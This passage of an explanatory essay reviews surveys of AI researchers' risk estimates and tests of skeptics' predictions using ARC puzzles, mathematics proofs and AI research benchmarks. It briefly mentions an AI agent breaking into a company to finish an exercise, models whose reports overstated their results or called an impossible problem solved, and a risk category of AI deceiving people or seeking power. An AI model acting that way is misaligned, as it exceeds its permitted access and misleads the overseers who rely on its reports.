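The labels also don't clearly separate present AI from future AI. The team's example of an alignment worry is making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not serve our interests, which could describe hospital software today. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use a superintelligent system to design a virus would probably be counted under malicious use. Karanam points out that few of the people who mentioned misuse described a particular case, so it's usually unclear how capable a system they had in mind. She also says the 3% "doesn't tell the full story," since more people worried about controlling future AI than mentioned existential risk.

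O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The researchers' top worries fit that description, but a list of worries can't show whether they also expect change to be slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### A 10% chance of disaster

AI Impacts asked its respondents how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the December 2024 round, the median answer was 10% and the average 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Answers varied widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 25%.

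The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% fourteen months later. This overstates the change, because the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, and when many of them answer 5% or 10%, a few different answers can move the median from one to the other. In 2024, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, just enough to bring the median to 10%. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

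The 2024 survey also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports the share of researchers who answered "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI helps to manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, authoritarian rulers control their people, or inequality grows | 69–72% each |
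| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |

AI Impacts' respondents largely agree with UCL's on the order of their worries. Both groups put misinformation well ahead of misaligned AI. The expected wait for human-level AI doesn't fully explain this order, because the same survey's combined forecast gave an even chance of it by 2042, well within the thirty years.

The two surveys are compatible because the 3% is the share of researchers who put existential risk first, not the share who think extinction is a real possibility. A researcher named Elena, for example, might see a 10% chance that AI will eventually end in catastrophe. She has also watched a faked video spread through her town before an election, and she expects this sort of thing to happen every year from now on. When UCL asks what worries her most, she writes "fake videos." When AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction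 or something similar, she enters 10%, and she rates her concern as "extreme" for false information and lower for misaligned AI. If every researcher thought as Elena does, UCL would have found that 0% put existential risk first, and AI Impacts would still have reported a median of 10%.

Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts survey, largely accepts this. She writes that researchers commonly seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction.

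Elena's answers are consistent, but someone who ranks superintelligence high would question her priorities. Measured in average deaths, as in the earlier worked example, fake videos can hardly outweigh a 10% chance of extinction. But much of her 10% might be for outcomes in which people lose power but survive, since the question covers both those and extinction. She might also think the danger is too far off for anyone to do much about it yet. Or she might have typed 10% because she had to give a number and 10% sounded suitably uncertain. The surveys didn't include questions about these explanations, so their results can't show whether researchers like Elena have good reasons for their ranking.

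Researchers who rank superintelligence low among their worries aren't necessarily indifferent to AI's risks. In the December 2024 round, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. Asked about the speed of AI development over the next five years, 34% wanted it to go faster, 34% slower and 29% at its current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show how far opinion has moved.

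### The dispute over AI Impacts' questions

Some researchers think the extinction figures reflect AI Impacts' outlook more than the risk from AI. Thomas Dietterich, whose 2015 list put near-term problems first, read the questions in the 2023 round and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." For some, respondents had to assume that human-level AI (HLMI) will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather fund careful studies of each risk.

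Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Critics also point out that some of AI Impacts' funding comes from groups that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

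These complaints combine non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't, with a framing effect, where the wording of a question changes the answers. The two problems need different evidence, and Grace has a much better reply to the complaint about non-response bias.

#### Who answers

Non-response bias could greatly affect the AI Impacts figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked nearly the same extinction question before the event began, gave an average answer of 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. Changes to the question and two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but these people had also chosen to attend. If AI Impacts mostly heard from people like them, its figures would be far too high.

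In October 2025, AI Impacts published a defense of the survey in which Grace explains how she tries to prevent this. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress." AI Impacts offered $50 and sent many reminders so that people with no special interest would answer too. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and most of them had probably left before the third page, where the survey first mentions extinction.

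Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace also works out a worst case, in which the 5% who left and another 5% who reached the extinction question but skipped it were the least worried people of all. The 2023 median would still be 5%.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. The survey asked how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had discussed it a few times at most, so it is unlikely to have been why they took part. Their median was also 5%, which makes it very hard to argue that people already deeply worried about the subject produced the 2023 result.

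Skeptics such as Dietterich may be staying away from the AI Impacts survey. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave people who declined a way to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. One reason they gave was that long-term risks get attention at the expense of "systemic problems." Grace mentions an informal poll suggesting that people with such motives might make up 10% of non-respondents, but she thinks that figure is probably too high.

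Even if 10% of the people who didn't take part in 2023 were boycotting the survey, the median would still be 5%. About 85% of those invited didn't take part, so the boycotters would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered zero, and the other nonparticipants resembled the people who answered, the median for the whole group would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. According to Grace, that answer was also 5%. A much smaller boycott would pull the 2024 median below 10%, because only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more.

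Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested a different source of bias. She ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and she suspects that junior researchers, who get less email, are more likely to reply. She also noted that AI Impacts doesn't recruit from the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers there might well have ranked bias and discrimination higher.

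#### Two response rates for one survey

Grace thinks the UCL survey is weaker than hers, and one of her reasons is its response rate, which she gives as 4%. O’Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures are correct, but they count different people:

| Stage | UCL, summer 2024 | AI Impacts, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 19,874 |
| Started (UCL) or responded (AI Impacts) | 7,595 (7.6%) | 2,052 (10.3%) |
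| Completed | 5,318 (5.3%) | – |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | 1,580 (8.0%) |

UCL's 7.6% includes everyone who began the survey, while Grace's 4% includes only those in the final analysis. She compares that 4% with the 15% from her own 2023 round, which includes everyone who entered any answer. A fairer comparison would be 7.6% with 15% for 2023, and 4.3% with 8.0% for the December 2024 round. AI Impacts has the higher figure in both cases, but the gap is smaller than Grace's comparison suggests.

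She also objects that UCL left out 20% of its completed surveys. The UCL team kept only people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form. AI Impacts dropped 23% of its own responses in December 2024 because it had invited some people by mistake.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey's results if the people who answer think like those who don't. Grace has checked this in several ways. O'Donovan and colleagues report no such check, but they acknowledge that people interested in questions like theirs won't be perfectly typical. They offered no payment, so interest may have had more influence on who responded. Their survey about researchers' values and responsibilities might have attracted people who already care about the social effects of AI, which could have raised the share who mention misuse or inequality, though nobody has measured whether it did.

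#### What the wording does

Grace's reply on framing is less convincing. AI Impacts randomly gives respondents one of three versions of the extinction question. One version covers the next hundred years, and another covers only people losing control of AI. Everyone also gets a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes. In 2023 the medians were all 5% or 10%, so these differences in wording hardly mattered. But every version mentions extinction and requires a percentage, so comparing them can't show how that shared wording affects the answers.

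Dietterich's objection to assuming HLMI doesn't apply to the main extinction question, which is about "future AI advances" in general. A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, is a bigger problem for her. The researchers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the same "1 in X" form. The answers were nearly a million times lower than those from people who saw the ordinary question.

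Grace says that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed this effect only once. She adds that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to give a whole percentage, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a sensible argument against rounding as the explanation. But if a few examples can change the answers that much, many people probably have no settled probability in mind until someone asks for one. That would support Dietterich, who doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis.

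A small poll by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet suggests that some experts would rather not give a number. The newspaper asked 50 researchers and other experts about the chance that AI causes extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group thought people know far too little to make an estimate. Nearly all of AI Impacts' respondents entered a number, but some may have shared that third view.

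UCL's open question has the advantage of not suggesting an answer, but people tend to write down whatever comes to mind first. In the summer of 2024, with an American presidential election approaching, fake news may have come to mind more easily than it would have a year later. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how varied and unsure their opinions are. That is a good reason to ask open questions as well, but the probabilities still have some value, because an open question about one worry doesn't measure how seriously people take their second or third.

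### A panel of risk specialists

A third study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), had 272 experts from 37 countries assess 24 AI risks on the same scale between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then change their own answers. The study had three rounds, and 214 people completed them all.

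For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organizations take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organizations take practical, cost-effective ones. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. Each also chose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns.

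| Risk | Average severity, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe with measures | Chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not in top five |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
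| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Not in the group above 10% | Not in top five |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Not in top five | About 17% | 9% | Not in top five |

The other two concerns in the top five were deliberate disinformation and surveillance (22.1%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%).

Dangerous capabilities tied for first place on severity, but the category is much broader than superintelligence. It covers any AI whose abilities could cause mass harm, including deception, weapons design, hacking and copying itself, whether the cause is a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. A separate category, AI that pursues its own goals, most closely matches the fear of losing control. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this as AI that acts against human goals, perhaps by deceiving people or seeking power. This category missed the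 top five on both severity and concern.

But the severity ranking understates dangers such as AI that pursues its own goals, because it averages scores on a scale that puts catastrophe only one step above severe harm. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm, the middle level, scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of doing almost nothing or killing millions. Human extinction scores no higher than a $100 billion loss. The experts gave AI that pursues its own goals about a 17% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information, yet false information ranked higher on average severity. By the chance of catastrophe alone, AI that pursues its own goals is about level with competition between developers.

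The differences within the top five are also tiny. The average scores run from 3.44 to 3.49, so the exact order means little.

This list covers only five years, so it is the kind of near-term list that Mitchell's sentence refers to if read narrowly. It excludes any danger from a superintelligence that arrives after 2030. Even so, the experts put the chance that AI pursuing its own goals would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at roughly one in six if nobody took new measures. They disagreed sharply about this risk. One wrote that no AI tool is yet advanced enough to create its own goals, while another warned of long, sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure.

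These percentages are probably too high. The panelists work on AI risk, and some volunteered through a public form, so they may worry more than most AI researchers. Only 4% of those who named an employer worked at a leading AI company. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and all 24 more than 5% even with new measures. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for an event with 800 million deaths instead of one million. The low financial threshold may also have raised the panel's figures. The team had already raised it from $10 billion because some of the risks cause more damage than that every year.

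A bias that inflates all 24 risks about equally wouldn't change their order, so the ranking may be more reliable than the percentages. The ranking only partly supports Mitchell. The panel placed AI that pursues its own goals below several more familiar dangers, as she would. But the category for AI that fails because it lacks ability or can't cope with changed conditions, which is very nearly how she defines the real problem, didn't make the top five for severity or for concern.

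## How the skeptics' predictions about AI's limits have fared

Surveys show what researchers expect and fear, but not who is right. Comparing what skeptics said machines could not do with what machines have since done gives better evidence. Some of the skeptics' predictions are too vague to check. Rodney Brooks's prediction about AI with the intentionality of a lizard runs until 2044, and people could argue for years about whether an agent that breaks into a company to finish an exercise already has it. Oren Etzioni's skepticism is easier to test because he listed in advance the events he would take as warnings.

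### Etzioni's four canaries

Etzioni's 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, which *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints with a critic's comments, proposed four early warnings of superintelligence. He called them canaries, after the birds coal miners used to take underground to warn them of bad air. He excluded victories at games such as Go, because people had done most of the work of framing the problem, and the full Turing test, because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. He thought the four canaries showed how far off human-level AI was.

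One of Etzioni's canaries was a limited Turing test. He told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa didn't know. The answer depends on seeing that "it" means the trophy, whereas in "because it was too small" it would mean the bag. Questions with this kind of ambiguity, which grammar alone can't resolve, are called Winograd schemas. Etzioni said a substantive conversation on a rich topic would count as the canary's death. Chatbots now have such conversations routinely, so by his standard this canary is dead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of a set of elementary questions correctly on a single try.

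Self-driving cars were another of Etzioni's warning signs, though he would count them only once they drove as well as people. This sign has partly appeared. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, but only within areas it had chosen, whereas a person with a license can drive in a town she has never seen.

The third canary was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. The shortage of radiologists that Mitchell described in June 2026 suggests that AI wasn't yet doing all of even one specialist's job. But *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary posted when the article appeared, points out that machines might gain an ability that nobody deploys because of safety concerns, so the shortage is weak evidence about what the software can do.

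Etzioni's remaining canary was a machine that frames its own learning problems. A teenager who wants to be independent, for example, decides to learn to drive, notices that she is bad at parallel parking, works out that her angle was wrong and tries again. Etzioni wrote that machines couldn't "even remotely" do any of this, which is now out of date. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI said in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, meaning it carried out the later stage of training by itself. In September another OpenAI model worked out the aims and rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. People still decided which model needed training and which games to play, so machines do much of what the teenager does after she decides to learn to drive, but they do less of the work of deciding what to learn.

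Etzioni chose his canaries, or warning milestones, by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more systematic method that draws on the judgment of many experts. Etzioni's choice of milestones has still held up fairly well, but his timing looks worse. He put the versatility of a five-year-old decades away, and within seven years AI had reached one of the milestones and appeared close to at least two others.

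### Colored grids

The skeptics' deeper doubts are about common sense and abstraction, which are hard to test with written questions because the answers may be in a model's training data. In 2019 François Chollet published a set of visual puzzles meant to avoid this problem, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on ideas that Chollet considered close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry.

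Here is a miniature puzzle of this kind. Models usually receive the colors as numbers.

| | Input | As numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | red |
| Second example | red, yellow, orange | 2 4 7 | yellow |
| Test | green, blue, yellow | 3 1 4 | ? |

Most people would answer "blue," the color in the middle. But the rule "take the second-smallest number" also fits both examples, and a solver using it will answer 3, which is green.

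ARC was hard for machines for about five years. The best program in a 2024 contest solved 54% of the hidden puzzles, and then an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a different hidden set. The contest's organizer, a foundation called ARC Prize, made a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. It kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static grids with small computer games that have no instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no preparation had beaten all 135 games and that every leading model scored below 1%.

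The latest scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Puzzle set | Introduced | Early AI score | OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 54% (best 2024 contest entry) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 24% (best 2025 contest entry) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% (best of four leading models) | 100% |

The rows exaggerate the change a little, because contest entries run without internet access and are much smaller than GPT-6.2. But scores within the contest rose nearly as much. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026.

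The first ARC-AGI-3 results may have made the models look more helpless than they were. The scoring compares how many actions the AI and a good human player take, then squares the ratio, so an AI that finished every level but needed ten times as many actions would score 1%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the failure to test software that didn't retain the model's reasoning as it played.

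ARC Prize now reports results both with and without a model's earlier reasoning. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it kept its earlier reasoning. The 100% in November also depended on keeping that reasoning. Allowing this seems fair, since a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, although ARC Prize believes a true AGI should manage with only the notes.

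Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after machines could finish the games, but that prediction failed in less than six months. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

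A model can get a high score by using a shortcut, as did the network that looked for blurry backgrounds instead of animals. Mitchell's group has been checking for this with ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside." *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell 2023) found that GPT-4 scored far below people. Two years later the best model's scores had caught up, so the group looked at how the models were getting their answers.

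Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 test grids to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the finished grid and state its rule in words. The researchers had similar answers from people in an earlier experiment. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples through some other pattern, and those that didn't fit at all.

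The miniature puzzle above is a simplified version of one of theirs. For the original, Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to delete the top and bottom objects, and one person wrote almost exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number and delete the first two, which worked on the examples but failed on the test.

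Given the puzzles as text and a programming tool, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, but 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The models also described their rules more in terms of cells, rows and values, while people described theirs in terms of shapes and lines.

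When the models were given pictures instead of numbers, accuracy alone erred in the other direction. It understated their capacity for abstraction, because they often found the rule but couldn't apply it. o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini's figures were 6% and 24%.

Beger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with people, who saw pictures. Nobody has tested whether people given only numbers would also use number tricks. The team also couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers. The rule a model writes down may not be the one it used, although the two matched in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

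*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses "anthropocentric bias," the mistake of dismissing an ability because a machine doesn't exercise it the way a person would. Someone could object on those grounds to dismissing the unintended rules, and Beger and colleagues partly agree, since they don't call the rules wrong. But a rule about color numbers fails as soon as somebody renumbers the colors, which is a defect whether a person or a machine uses it.

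#### What later tests found

The three models in that study are old by now. In September 2026 Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to see whether a model that solves a puzzle can do anything else with the rule. For each puzzle the model had to:

- write the rule as a program,
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it,
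- invent a pair that does,
- repair a pair that doesn't,
- work backward from an output to a possible input.

On familiar ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the three American models produced the right grid 84% to 89% of the time. The five models passed all the extra tests on 21% to 58% of these puzzles, depending on the model, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a solver that passes each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time. The models also contradicted themselves, which is more worrying. When a model had written a correct program for the rule but failed another test, its failed answer agreed with its program only about a fifth of the time.

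These results have two important limits. The researchers mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money, and they didn't give the five tests to a group of ordinary people. They kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right grid, which shows that the puzzle is solvable but not how often people would pass all five tests. Without that figure, nobody can tell how large the gap between machines and people is.

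*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) further complicates the skeptics' case. The team, which includes researchers at Mitchell's institute, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested only models that anyone can download. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with 63% accuracy that made mistakes at random would solve all ten about 1% of the time. So the models seem to have grasped some rules well and many others only partly.

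Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that puzzles involving the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, produced similar internal patterns even when the rules and scenes were quite different. This is abstraction in the ordinary sense of the word, but the patterns corresponded much more to the operations than to the broader concepts the puzzles illustrate, such as "inside and outside." The models had the most trouble with counting and ordering.

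### Mathematics and software

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, far beyond what most researchers forecast in 2023. By July 2026, OpenAI listed the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines, among the problems GPT-5.6 Sol had solved. On September 8, the company announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that as many as 10,000 agents worked on it.

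In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Claude then helped Anthropic cut it to 76,000 lines, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

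No model can have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training text, so the result counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar text, as the unit distance solution did. It is also hard to reconcile with the view of van Rooij and colleagues, who expected only "decoys" that fail rigorous tests, because few tests are more rigorous than a proof checker. They could answer that they meant human-like thinking in general.

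Klainerman, a mathematician, accepts that many of the new proofs are correct but remains a skeptic. He thinks the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts. In his best example, Niels Abel proved in the nineteenth century that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Galois's idea transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks there is so far no evidence that AI can do what Galois did.

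The distinction is real, but skeptics who draw it concede a lot. Ten years ago a skeptic could have said that no machine would settle the Riemann hypothesis itself without human-like insight. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would surpass people at mathematics within a few years, including at making conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible, but mathematicians will be able to judge whether it comes true.

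Programming has changed nearly as much, and the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Like the long proofs, this counts against Yann LeCun's argument about accumulating errors.

### Where the best models still fail

*Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

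A small rate of random errors would produce a fall of about that size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes that come at random, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, which is close to the 86% average. The top models also got every family right when they had several chances, so they seem to have the abilities but use them unreliably. Visual perception is the exception. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text.

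Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the exam isn't a fair sample of everyday life. But it supports Mitchell's point about trust. If a clerk proved theorems and then miscounted four coffee mugs, her colleagues wouldn't know which of her other work to check.

Consistency also differs between models that look alike on a single test. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one group in every run, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. The failure described in the title is a different kind, and better problem-solving may not fix it. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the November model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds it brilliant at very hard problems but poor at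 working out what the user wanted.

#### AI as an AI researcher

The most consequential gap is in AI research, because a machine that could do all of it might start the loop of self-improvement that Chan and colleagues describe. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised. Neither of the two main models had seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Their reports overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

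This is the best evidence for Klainerman's view that new ideas still come from people. But it covers one task, and Epoch AI set a high standard by measuring the models against an idea that had worked. Most human researchers trying to match a recent advance would probably fail too.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November, covers more ordinary work. The company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

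Software agents can work successfully for the equivalent of a day, yet the failure rate on other tasks of a few hours is above half. The likely reason is that a well-specified program comes with tests, so the agent can tell when it is wrong, while a researcher's request more often depends on things that nobody wrote down. If so, the unstated background that Dreyfus described is still a problem for machines, even though they have learned a great deal of it from text.

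### Two ways to read the gaps

Mitchell and her colleagues would say that the remaining failures all occur because the models lack the kind of understanding that lets a person apply a newly learned rule in any direction. Models that state a rule correctly and then break it are good evidence for this, and so are the first results on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.4 could produce the right grid for most of the older puzzles, but it scored 0.26% when the format changed from grids to games.

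These gaps may instead be closing as the earlier ones did. An AI first scored above 85% on the first ARC set about five years after its release, on the second in under fifteen months and on the third in under six months. In July, when the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto remarked that simply extending the trend would have models mastering the games by the end of the year. They did so in less than two months. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also mentions significant progress on its elementary questions over the previous six months.

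People who expect AI to close every gap are relying mostly on tests with a fixed format and a definite right answer, which are the easiest to train for, and the companies knew that ARC scores made headlines. Skeptics can keep saying "it doesn't really understand" whatever the results, if they are free to choose a new test each time AI passes the last one. Etzioni deserves credit for committing to his list in advance.

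Neither side has published a full set of forecasts, but the two readings imply different things about the next few years:

| | If understanding is missing | If the gaps are closing |
|---|---|---|
| New puzzles that people find easy | Models fail badly each time the format changes | Models do well on the day of release |
| Elementary questions | Consistency stalls, or the errors move to other questions | Consistency passes 99%, with pictures last |
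| Rules behind correct answers | Shortcuts stay common as scores rise | Shortcuts fall to about the human level |
| AI research | Agents speed up known kinds of work, and people supply the new methods | Agents match human methods they haven't seen |
| Mathematics | Machines prove theorems, and people invent the concepts | Machines also produce definitions that mathematicians adopt |

By OpenAI's own figures, success on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 points in seven months. At that rate, it would pass 90% around the end of 2027. Progress rarely stays linear for that long, and the remaining tasks are presumably harder. But if the success rate were still near 50% by then, that would be good evidence for the skeptics' view.

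The view that the gap is closing has so far predicted test scores better. Researchers have hardly tested it on shortcuts, because the detailed study of rules covered models from 2025 and *PotARCin* covered models from early 2026, before any model had mastered the games. Mitchell's group could resolve much of the uncertainty by repeating both experiments with GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 at full reasoning effort, and by giving the same five tests to a few hundred people.
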